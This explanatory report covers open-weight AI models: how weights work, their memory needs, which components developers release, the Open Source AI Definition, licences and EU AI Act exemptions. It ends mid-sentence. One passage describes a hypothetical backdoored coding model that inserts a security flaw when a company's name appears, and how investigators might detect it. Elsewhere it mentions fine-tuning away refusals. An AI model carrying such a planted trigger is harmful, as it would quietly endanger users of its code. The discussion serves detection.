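# Open-weight AI models: what is open about them, and whether they speed development, undercut developers or create security risks

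## What are model weights, and what does releasing them allow?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private. Other people can use the model only through an app or an API, which lets their own programs send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether these releases speed up AI development, threaten the businesses of closed developers, or create security risks that closed models avoid.

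### Training a model and running it

Weights, also called parameters, determine how a model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as numbers that adjust how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. In a language model, software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers, where the computer multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. The final result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

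A model's weights start out random, so its predictions are useless at first. During training, the developer's computers work through an enormous amount of text, compare each prediction with the token that followed, and adjust the weights slightly in a way that would have improved the prediction. The main training run for GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, used 28.5 trillion tokens, according to the company's developer page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*.

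The product of that run, a base model, continues text well but makes a poor assistant. To make it a usable one, the developer trains it further on example conversations and on tasks where a successful answer earns a reward. This stage, called post-training, can matter a great deal. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and its successor share a base model, and in the model card *GLM-5.3* the company attributes every gain to post-training. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, rose from 46.2 to 66.9.

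Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. A law firm might use its own contracts, or a university might use texts in a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did, because the model already has most of the ability it needs.

### Sending a request or downloading a file

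Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and office tasks, on 1 December 2026. Customers can either use it through Bedrock, Amazon's hosted service, or download the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

With a hosted service, customers send text to the operator's computers, which run the model and return a reply. The operator charges for each token and can filter requests, replace the model with a newer version or close a customer's account.

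Someone who downloads the model gets files that hold the weights and a description of how to arrange them. Free software loads the files into memory and runs the model, and the text never has to leave the user's own machines. The download page for another model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives one command to install the software and another to start a server on the user's machine. That server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a program written for a closed service may need little more than a new address.

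Other companies can also download the weights and sell access to the model, which they can't do with a closed model unless its developer agrees. Two days after Ergo's release, the price-comparison page *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers. The cheapest charged $0.90 per million input tokens, compared with $1.00 on Amazon's own service.

### What a large model needs

To run at a practical speed, a model's weights must fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculation. The memory in bytes is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often publish a model at 16 bits per weight. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, a step known as quantization, shrinks the file at some cost in accuracy. Z.ai lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, which gives these figures:

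| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Fewest 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | 19 |
| 8 | 744 GB | 10 |
| 4 | 372 GB | 5 |

Real files are somewhat larger. Z.ai's headline figure is 744 billion weights, but the research firm SemiAnalysis counts about 753 billion in the published file. At 16 bits each, they take up 1,507 GB, consistent with the 1.51 terabytes that the software developer Simon Willison reported in *Z.ai releases GLM-5.2*. The hosting company FriendliAI's 4-bit version, described in *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, takes up about 410 GB, partly because the company left one group of weights at 16 bits. FriendliAI's instructions are for dividing the model over four or eight accelerators. A quarter of the model is too big for an 80 GB chip, so a user with chips of that size needs eight, three more than the table suggests.

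These figures exclude working memory, which the accelerators use during inference to store intermediate results for every token in the conversation. GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens. Dell's page for the 8-bit version, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists three compatible machines, all data-centre servers.

Z.ai also describes GLM-5.2 as having 40 billion "active" parameters, which can make the model sound much smaller than it is. GLM-5.2 has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the weights is used to calculate each token. This greatly reduces computation, but all the weights usually still have to be held in memory because the next token may use different ones.

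Newer models need even more memory. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its 4-bit version takes up 626 GB, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Ergo launch* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so its weights would fill 1,400 GB even at 4 bits. Anyone can download these models, but very few people own a machine that can run them. Memory also limits what people do with the weights, because full fine-tuning takes several times more memory than inference. Hugging Face lists 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3 but only three fine-tuned ones, so outsiders seem to put most of their effort into making models this large fit in memory.

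Small models need much less memory. Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has about 7 billion weights. They take up 14 GB at 16 bits each and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Some models are smaller still. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone, without any signal. Among the ten text-generation models downloaded most from Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some were about 400 times larger than others. A claim about open-weight models may therefore be true of those that need a data centre but false of those that run on a phone, or the reverse.

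### Five properties of open models

The most widely used account of what a release changes comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but several worked for organisations that publish or host open models, among them Meta and Hugging Face. They count a model as open if its weights are widely available, whatever else the developer shares or withholds, and they name five properties that set such models apart from closed ones:

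- broader access
- greater customisability
- the ability to adapt and run the model locally
- the developer's inability to withdraw access
- the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use

Broader access comes directly from releasing the weights. Expertise and the cost of hardware still limit who can use a model, as the memory figures show, but restrictions on who may download it tend to fail. Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers in February 2023, but by March copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. The other four properties follow from having the file.

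Anyone who has the weights can change them, and so can customise the model in ways its developer never planned. Kapoor and colleagues cite work that improved open models in particular languages. Users can also fine-tune away the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The difference from closed models is partly one of degree, because some closed developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs and similar problems have arisen there. But those developers choose which fine-tuning methods to offer and can stop offering them.

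A hospital or bank that runs a model locally can process confidential records without sending them to another company. When Amazon (2026), which sells cloud computing and the chips that run these models, released Ergo, it said that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for hobbyists who run models themselves, found that members valued control over their data and over the stability of the model, and saw commercial APIs as opaque and invasive. Running a model locally also lets someone plan a fraud without sending their prompts to another company.

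Developers cannot fully withdraw a released model because people can copy the file. Websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but motivated people can still find a copy that someone stored or reposted. Developers also cannot make sure that users install a corrected version if someone discovers a fault. This permanence helps scientists, because a downloaded model stays available for as long as someone keeps the file. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire old models, and researchers then cannot repeat experiments that relied on them.

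Developers cannot monitor the use of released weights on their own, because inference runs on computers they do not operate. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that host models for others know which models they serve, and could work with developers on some forms of monitoring. Model size therefore matters, because someone who cannot afford ten accelerators and rents access to GLM-5.2 is visible to at least one company, while someone running a 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop is not. How much the loss of monitoring and withdrawal matters for security depends on what the models can do, which later sections discuss.

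The benefits and risks thus come from the same properties, and people disagree about which is which. Earlier research treated the ability to remove safeguards as a danger, but some users in *Open AI in the Wild* sought it out because they rejected the idea that a company should decide what they may ask. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, open-weight models distribute power, reduce single points of failure and make safety research easier, but also have greater potential for misuse. It is hard to remove the risks and keep the benefits, because a developer able to recall a dangerous model from every computer could also recall a model that a hospital had come to depend on.

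### Releases from LLaMA to Ergo

Developers published model weights before 2023, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, but the current run of large releases began with LLaMA. The dates below come mainly from *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture by Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and argues for them.

| Weights released | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) |
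| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) |

The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 43 times as many. Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July 2026, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. DeepSeek-R1 was an open release of a strong reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight release since GPT-2.

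Some developers now sell access to a model before they release its weights. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers three days before the public release, and Moonshot AI sold Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API before it published the weights.

Meta dominated the early part of this history, and Chinese companies have supplied most of the leading models since: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. American companies have lately returned in force. Besides Ergo, there are current open-weight models from Meta (Muse Spark Open), Nvidia (Nemotron) and Google (Gemma), while Mistral publishes the best-known European ones. Nearly all these developers have something else to sell, whether API access, cloud computing or chips. In early December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models and Ergo led the American ones, about three and six months behind the best closed models by the reckoning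 of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

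## Which parts of a model are shared, and which are withheld?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has made one decision out of about a dozen. The architecture, training data, code and tests are separate items, and the developer can share or withhold each of them. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gave the best-known early account of openness as a matter of degree. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, studied releases from 2018 to 2022 and arranged them in six levels:

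- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the model (DeepMind's Gopher)
- staged, where the developer releases a model gradually (OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months)
- hosted, where people use the model through a website or app (Midjourney)
- API access (OpenAI's GPT-3)
- downloadable, where the weights are public but the developer withholds other components, such as the training data
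- fully open, where everything is public (EleutherAI's GPT-J)

Most open-weight models are at the downloadable level, which now covers very different releases. One company may publish weights and an announcement, while another also publishes trillions of tokens of training data. Looking at each component separately helps to tell these releases apart.

### Architecture, weights and inference code

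An architecture is the plan of a model's calculation: how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. Every usable open-weight release includes it, because without it the weights are only a list of numbers. Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 80 layers and 256 experts, the groups of weights it selects from. Other developers can copy a published design, as Z.ai did when it took GLM-5's attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, from DeepSeek. A model built from the architecture alone is untrained and produces nonsense.

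The final weights turn that plan into a working model. Anyone who has them can run the model, fine-tune it and experiment on it, but cannot work out from them how to train the same model again or get a list of its training texts.

Inference code is the software that runs the model. Without it, anyone who has the weights would have to write their own, which is difficult for an unusual architecture. Many developers rely on existing free programs, as Amazon does with Transformers and vLLM for Ergo. Inference code gives users control over how the model runs, but no information about how the developer trained it.

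Some developers also publish the weights of the base model, which is the model before post-training. Others can then build a different assistant from it without first undoing the developer's choices about tone, refusals or reasoning style. Researchers can also compare the two models to measure what post-training added. Someone who has only the finished assistant can still fine-tune it, but cannot make that comparison. Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B without its base model, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit.

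### Checkpoints, training code and data

Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. For its first OLMo models, Ai2 published more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps, according to *OLMo* (2024). Researchers can use them to find out when a model acquired an ability or a bias, which the final weights alone don't show. Developers can also use them to resume training from an earlier point.

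Training code contains the instructions for the training run, including how fast to adjust the weights and in what order to present the data. Other developers can reuse it on their own data, but to reproduce a model they also need the original data. With only the data, they would have to guess at many settings.

The training data allows the widest range of checks. A novelist can search it for their book, and a privacy regulator can search it for personal details. Researchers can look for test questions that would inflate a model's scores, or for documents that someone planted to change the model's behaviour. Without the data, the novelist can only prompt the model and see whether it recites the book. If it does, the data probably included the book or long quotations from it. If it doesn't, the book may still have been in the data, because models don't memorise most of what they train on.

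Data also helps people who want to improve a model. Amazon warns that further training an open-weight model without its original data can make it worse at things it could already do. Amazon had a reason to stress the problem, since it was advertising Nova Forge, its own service for building custom models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained a smaller model further on a mix that included new legal datasets, which it released for other developers to use. The model's average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7.

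Post-training has its own data, which may include tasks paired with a program or another model that grades the answers. A developer with these reward setups can repeat the training or aim it at a different goal. Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. The model card *GLM-5.3* reports the gains but does not describe the tasks or graders that produced them, so outsiders can use the improved model but cannot reproduce the improvement from the card.

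### Data descriptions, evaluation code and technical reports

A developer that keeps its data private can still describe it. A good description lets readers judge which languages, periods and kinds of writing a model learned from, though they cannot search the data for a particular work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* divides its training data into 19 categories and reports that the largest, filtered and synthetic web text, made up about 49% of the first phase of training and 38% of the second. *GLM-5* explains how Z.ai selected web pages and says that the collection of code grew by 28%, but it mostly describes filtering methods.

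Some descriptions of training data give almost no detail. For its closed Nova models, Amazon listed "licensed data, proprietary data, open source datasets, and publicly available data". Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures, gave it zero for its licensed sources. Amazon had named *The New York Times* as one but had not said whether there were others.

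Descriptions can also change how readers interpret a model's scores. Nvidia discloses that it generated training questions from the training portions of public benchmarks, leaving out the test questions. In an experiment on one of its base models, adding this material raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. This is a legitimate way to train a model, but anyone comparing its score with a rival's would want to know about it and could not have learned it from the weights alone.

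Evaluation code runs the tests and marks the answers. Outsiders can use it to check a published score or test another model in the same way. If the developer withholds it, they have to approximate the setup, and small differences can change the score. Z.ai reports a score of 66.9 for GLM-5.3 on the software engineering test DeepSWE, while Amazon reports 69.5 for the same model. The two companies may have used different versions or settings. For two other benchmarks, Z.ai replaced some of the official checks for cheating with inspection by a language model, because it found that the official checks rejected valid work. An outsider would need the details of that inspection to reproduce the scores.

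Amazon also uses private tests. On its internal test of software engineering, Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6, whereas on DeepSWE Kimi won by 77.9 to 74.2. Amazon considers its private tasks the more objective measure because it keeps them out of training. That is a good reason for secrecy, but customers have to trust Amazon's results on the test that its own model won.

A technical report explains how a model's parts fit together, and the best reports also describe what failed. Z.ai tried limiting half the layers to nearby text to reduce computation, and found that the model lost about 30 points on a test of long documents. Other developers can learn from that result without repeating the experiment, though they cannot rerun Z.ai's training from the report alone. Without a report, they would have to infer Z.ai's reasoning from the finished model.

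### What recent releases include

Data is the component most often missing. In August 2026 Mozilla rated each component of sixteen notable open releases as available, partly available or unavailable. None of the releases included the "data recipe" expected of open-source AI by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much is missing.

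Two details limit the finding. The ten-point definition that Mozilla prints beside its table is the older one for software, which doesn't mention training data; the data requirement comes from a separate definition for AI. The finding also applies only to those sixteen releases, not to every open model. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code.

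The table below compares four releases, using their developers' reports, model cards and announcements. "None listed" means that these documents mention no such release, though one may exist. The data entries for GLM-5.3 come from the GLM-5 report, which the GLM-5.3 model card cites.

| Component | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Ergo (Amazon) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 744 billion | 1.1 trillion | 550 billion | 7 billion and 32 billion |
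| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base-model weights | None listed | None listed | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None listed | None listed | None listed | Yes |
| Training code | Report links to unspecified "code" | None listed | Training recipes | Yes |
| Main training data | General description | None listed | Many datasets, plus a breakdown by category | Full mix |
| Post-training data and rewards | Description of methods | None listed | Datasets, training environments and a reward model | Datasets and code |
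| Evaluation | Detailed settings | Scores, some from private tests | Library of test environments | Code |

Amazon calls Ergo "fully open-weights", which is accurate because the term refers only to the model's weights. The release includes little information about how Amazon made the model. Ergo also comes under Amazon's own licence, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, describes as generous but not open source.

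Nemotron is harder to classify because Nvidia promises "the training data" in its summary, but the report lists only the datasets added since an earlier Nemotron model. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a white paper, gave the amount of data to be released for the whole family as more than 10 trillion tokens, while Nvidia trained Ultra on 20 trillion. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because developers often repeat good data during training, but these figures do not show that an outsider could reassemble the whole set. The release is still useful to other developers. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another model, cites Nvidia's pre-training and post-training datasets and its software for reinforcement learning.

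The Open Source Initiative publishes a comparison of open weights and open-source AI. It describes open-weight developers as withholding the training code, data and checkpoints. Nemotron doesn't fit that description well, since Nvidia shares much more than weights. The European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, handles such cases better because it assesses each component separately. In August 2026 it ranked OLMo fourth, with OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM far below.

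### Why developers withhold data

Copyright is an obvious reason to withhold training data. Large training sets contain many works that the developer does not own, so publishing the data may mean distributing copies of them. It also lets potential plaintiffs search the data. Licences create a similar problem. Amazon's agreement with *The New York Times* lets it train on the newspaper's content, but permission to train on articles does not in itself allow a developer to redistribute them.

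Privacy is another reason to withhold training data. Web pages contain names, addresses and accounts of people's illnesses, and post-training data can include conversations with real users. A developer that publishes such material cannot get every copy back. Solaiman lists consent, privacy and intellectual property as reasons for withholding data, and adds competition and the risk of misuse as reasons for withholding the code and settings that would help someone build a similar model.

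These legal reasons explain why a developer keeps its data private better than they explain why it refuses to describe that data. A breakdown by source or category need not include copyrighted text or personal information. Publishing one might still attract lawsuits, but it could also help competitors, and the pattern of releases suggests that competition matters. Z.ai publishes its architecture in detail but says much less about its data. Nvidia and Ai2, which share the most data of the developers in the table, also have the least to lose from helping a rival. Nvidia sells the chips that other companies use to train models, so it can profit when they use its datasets, and Ai2 is a non-profit whose purpose includes open research.

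Websites have also placed more restrictions on the automated collection of their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the terms of service and robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains behind the public training sets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, the last of which Ai2 built for OLMo. A robots.txt file tells automated programs that collect web pages where they may go. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three sets came from sites whose robots.txt file completely barred at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the figure was 5–7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

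These figures are more than two years old, and robots.txt files are not legally binding, but the figures show why a developer might become more secretive. Rivals now find it harder to collect the data that it gathered before the restrictions, and website owners can use a published list of sources to decide whom to block or sue. The restrictions also affect the projects most willing to share. Many public datasets depend on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. Among the largest sites in C4, those that barred Common Crawl accounted for 13.3% of tokens, compared with 4.1% for those that barred Meta.

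Longpre and colleagues could carry out this audit only because the three datasets were public. A developer that publishes its data invites scrutiny that a secretive competitor avoids, even if both collected the same pages. This gives developers another reason not to disclose their data, and it means the best evidence about training data comes from the developers most open about it.

### What researchers can study with a full release

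Ai2 released almost everything used to build Olmo 3, including the roughly 6 trillion tokens in its main training mix, the pool of 9 trillion from which it selected them, every intermediate checkpoint, the training logs and the code for each stage. Ettinger and colleagues emphasise that this lets readers trace a model's chain of reasoning back to the training data. If the model makes a strange claim about a medicine, for instance, a researcher can look for training documents that might have led to it.

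A full release can also settle questions about experiments on other models. Many studies of reinforcement learning start from an open-weight model and reward it for correct answers to mathematics problems. In some of them, meaningless rewards improved the model's scores about as much as real ones. One explanation is that the test questions were already in the model's training data, so almost any further training brought out memorized answers. Researchers cannot easily check this when the developer withholds that data. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released a set of reinforcement-learning problems that excluded overlaps with the earlier training data, so that researchers could measure the effect of the rewards themselves.

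Checkpoints have also been useful outside AI engineering. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model, from early in training to about 4 trillion tokens, to study how a model's internal numbers become better predictors of activity in the two halves of the human brain. The researchers chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints from the three stages of Olmo 3's base training to study how models learn language. Earlier full releases helped researchers study memorisation and how models acquire concepts, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

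Few people can rebuild the model from such a release. Training and evaluating Olmo 3 Think 32B, the larger reasoning model, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour for each chip, Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding earlier research. Ai2 therefore also published a sample of 150 billion tokens for smaller experiments. The model is far smaller than GLM-5.3 or Ergo, and nobody has yet released a model of their size as openly. A model this open can still perform well for its size. The later Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics test, compared with 70.9 for Qwen 3 32B, though it scored lower on GPQA, with 57.5 to Qwen's 67.3.

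### Do open weights make a model transparent?

A model's weights are harder to understand than a program's source code, so comparing the two, as people sometimes do, is misleading. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read, so if a banking program charges a fee twice, someone can find the lines responsible and see what they do. Weights are billions of unlabeled numbers produced by training, and a single number usually means nothing on its own. The European Open Source AI Index calls weights "the most inscrutable component" of a model.

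Weights still allow much more investigation than a typical API. A researcher can record the numbers that pass between layers, change some of them and observe how the output changes. The brain study depended on this kind of access. Researchers can also run as many tests as they can afford. These experiments can reveal a good deal about how a model works, but the results are often partial.

An investigator's chance of finding planted behaviour depends on which components the developer releases. Suppose someone trained a coding model to insert a security flaw whenever a particular company's name appears. An investigator with the weights could try millions of prompts and never include that name. Examining the model's internal numbers might reveal something odd, but finding nothing would not prove the model safe. With the training data, the investigator could search for examples that pair the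 name with faulty code, provided they had some idea what to look for. The data is too large for anyone to read in full. At 250 words a minute, reading Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens would take more than 30,000 years. Solaiman noted in 2023 that few tools existed for analysing datasets of this size.

The culprit could also leave the incriminating examples out of the published data. To catch that, the investigator would need the checkpoints, the training code and the order of the data, which Ai2 released for the first OLMo. Repeating the whole run would cost millions of dollars, but the investigator could load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next one and compare the results. Small differences between machines would make an exact match unlikely, but a large discrepancy would suggest that the developer didn't use the published data.

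## When does a model count as open source?

Software developers call a program "open source" if anyone may run, read, change and share it. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate standard for AI, the Open Source AI Definition. To meet it, a developer must publish much more than a model's weights, and few of the best-known open-weight models qualify.

### What the definition requires

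The definition begins with four freedoms, which it takes from the free software movement. Anyone must be free to:

- use the system for any purpose, without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its components
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it for any purpose, with or without modifications

People need the right materials to exercise these freedoms, so the developer must also provide the "preferred form" for making modifications. For a machine-learning system, this means the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". The code includes the code that filtered the data and the settings for the training run. The data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It covers where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and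 filtered it, and where to get any data that is public or for sale.

The definition applies the same requirements to a whole system, a model or a set of weights, so a developer who calls only the weights open source must still provide the code and data information for them.

The Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't always require developers to share the training data itself, although people often say it does. Some of the confusion comes from the Initiative's own documents. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides data into four classes. Developers must share "open" data, which anyone may copy and redistribute. They must explain where to get data that is public but not open, or that others can buy. For data they cannot share, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough. The definition's own text is looser and requires only a list of the public data and where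 to find it. A developer that kept its cleaned copy of an open dataset private might therefore satisfy the definition but not the FAQ. Slides from the Initiative's *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025) return to the stricter version, listing the actual dataset as a requirement "when legally possible".

People also often confuse the AI definition with the ten-point definition for software, as Mozilla did. Someone who applied the software definition to a file of weights might check only the licence and call the model open source. But that definition's second point requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The Open Source Initiative wrote the AI definition because nobody could say clearly what that form was for a model.

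### Should open source require the training data?

Critics of the definition think a description of the training data is a poor substitute for the data. As the Open Source Initiative summarises their view, anything less than full access compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. In the earlier example of the coding model with a planted security flaw, the developer can search the training data, delete the planted examples and train again. An outsider who has only a description can collect similar documents and train a similar model. But the description would not have mentioned the planted examples, so the new model probably won't have the flaw, and the outsider would learn nothing about what was wrong with the original.

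The developer also writes the description of the training data, and outsiders can't check it. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, which broadly favours the definition, reports a consensus that the key elements of an AI system are its training data, code and parameters. The definition requires all of the code and parameters but accepts a description in place of some of the data.

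Part of the Open Source Initiative's reply is that developers can't always legally publish their training data. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on its patients' records but not to publish them. Some Indigenous communities control how others may share their knowledge, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. An article from All Things Open adds that EU copyright exceptions let developers train on material that they may not redistribute. If open-source developers had to publish all their training data, they could train only on data that is free to share, while closed developers could use far more. If a hospital described its data well, another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

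The other part of the reply is that people usually modify a model by starting from its trained weights. Volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a model than access to the data. The software definition doesn't guarantee that outsiders can reproduce a program exactly either.

The Initiative has the better argument about modification. A law firm that wants to adapt a model to its contracts needs the weights and some code, but has little use for trillions of tokens of web text. The critics are right about study, which is also one of the four freedoms. The legal argument for withholding data is strong for medical records but much weaker for web pages, where a developer may be unable to share its data or may prefer not to help people sue it. The FAQ says only that the reasons for withholding data must be "explainable",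 and nobody is responsible for judging the explanations.

The dispute currently affects few prominent models. Olmo 3 would satisfy the critics too, because Ai2 published the model's full training mix, while most others don't meet even the more lenient definition. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quotes Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, defending the definition on the grounds that it requires more than many "ostensibly Open Source models" provide.

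### What licences allow

A developer that publishes every component of a model can still use a licence to restrict what people do with them. Licences for open-weight models range from a few sentences to long contracts.

The MIT licence, the simplest in common use, lets anyone use, change and sell the work, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. DeepSeek released R1 under it. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss and Ai2 for Olmo 3, gives similar permissions and adds a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Users must mark any files they change, and they lose the patent licence if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the work. Both licences allow commercial use at any scale, and neither requires the developer to release anything it has kept back, such as the training data.

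Meta's community licence for Llama is free for most users but has conditions that these two lack. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Everyone else must follow an acceptable use policy, which bars military uses and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law, among other things. Both conditions conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, although the first affects few companies and many people would support the second.

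Moonshot AI took a milder approach with Kimi K2 in 2025. It used the MIT licence but added one condition, that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Large companies can use the model without permission or payment.

### Which models pass?

There is no official list of open-source models, because the Open Source Initiative reviews legal documents and leaves it to others to assess individual systems. While it was drafting the definition, however, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because of missing components, unsuitable terms or both. The Initiative says these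 results are not certifications.

Applying the same test to three later models gives these verdicts:

| Model | Licence for the weights | Full training code | Data information | Open source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes, with the data itself | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | No | General description | No |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Meta's community licence | No | General description | No |

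DeepSeek-R1 fails only because of what DeepSeek withheld, and Llama 3.1 would fail on its licence even if Meta published all its data.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is harder to judge, because the definition would let Nvidia keep some datasets private if it could not share them. Nvidia would then have to describe those datasets well enough for a skilled person to assemble equivalent data. Its breakdown into 19 categories is more than most companies offer, but that person would need to know much more than the share of "web text".

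### What the label is worth in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some of its duties. General-purpose models are those that can do a wide range of tasks. The table shows how the duties differ, based on the current text of the law and the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
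|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

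The exemption reduces paperwork but doesn't remove the duties about training data. The European Commission's *Recital 104* justifies these duties on the grounds that an open-source release may reveal little about the data or how the developer respected copyright.

A model qualifies only if its provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require an additional licence above a certain number of users. Meta's 700-million-user clause closely fits that last description. Whether Kimi K2's condition is allowed is less clear, because the Commission lets licences require attribution but objects to restrictions that begin at a certain number of users.

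A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, for instance by making it free for academics but not for businesses. A company that offers its weights as a free download can still qualify if it also sells optional services, such as a paid API.

The EU test is easier to meet than the Open Source AI Definition in two ways. It does not require the training code or detailed information about the training data, so a model like DeepSeek-R1 could pass the EU test and fail the Initiative's. The European Commission also accepts proportionate safety terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to the public, while the Initiative requires that a model be available for any use. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

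#### The limit for systemic risk

The most capable models lose the exemption altogether. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A common estimate of the total multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six:

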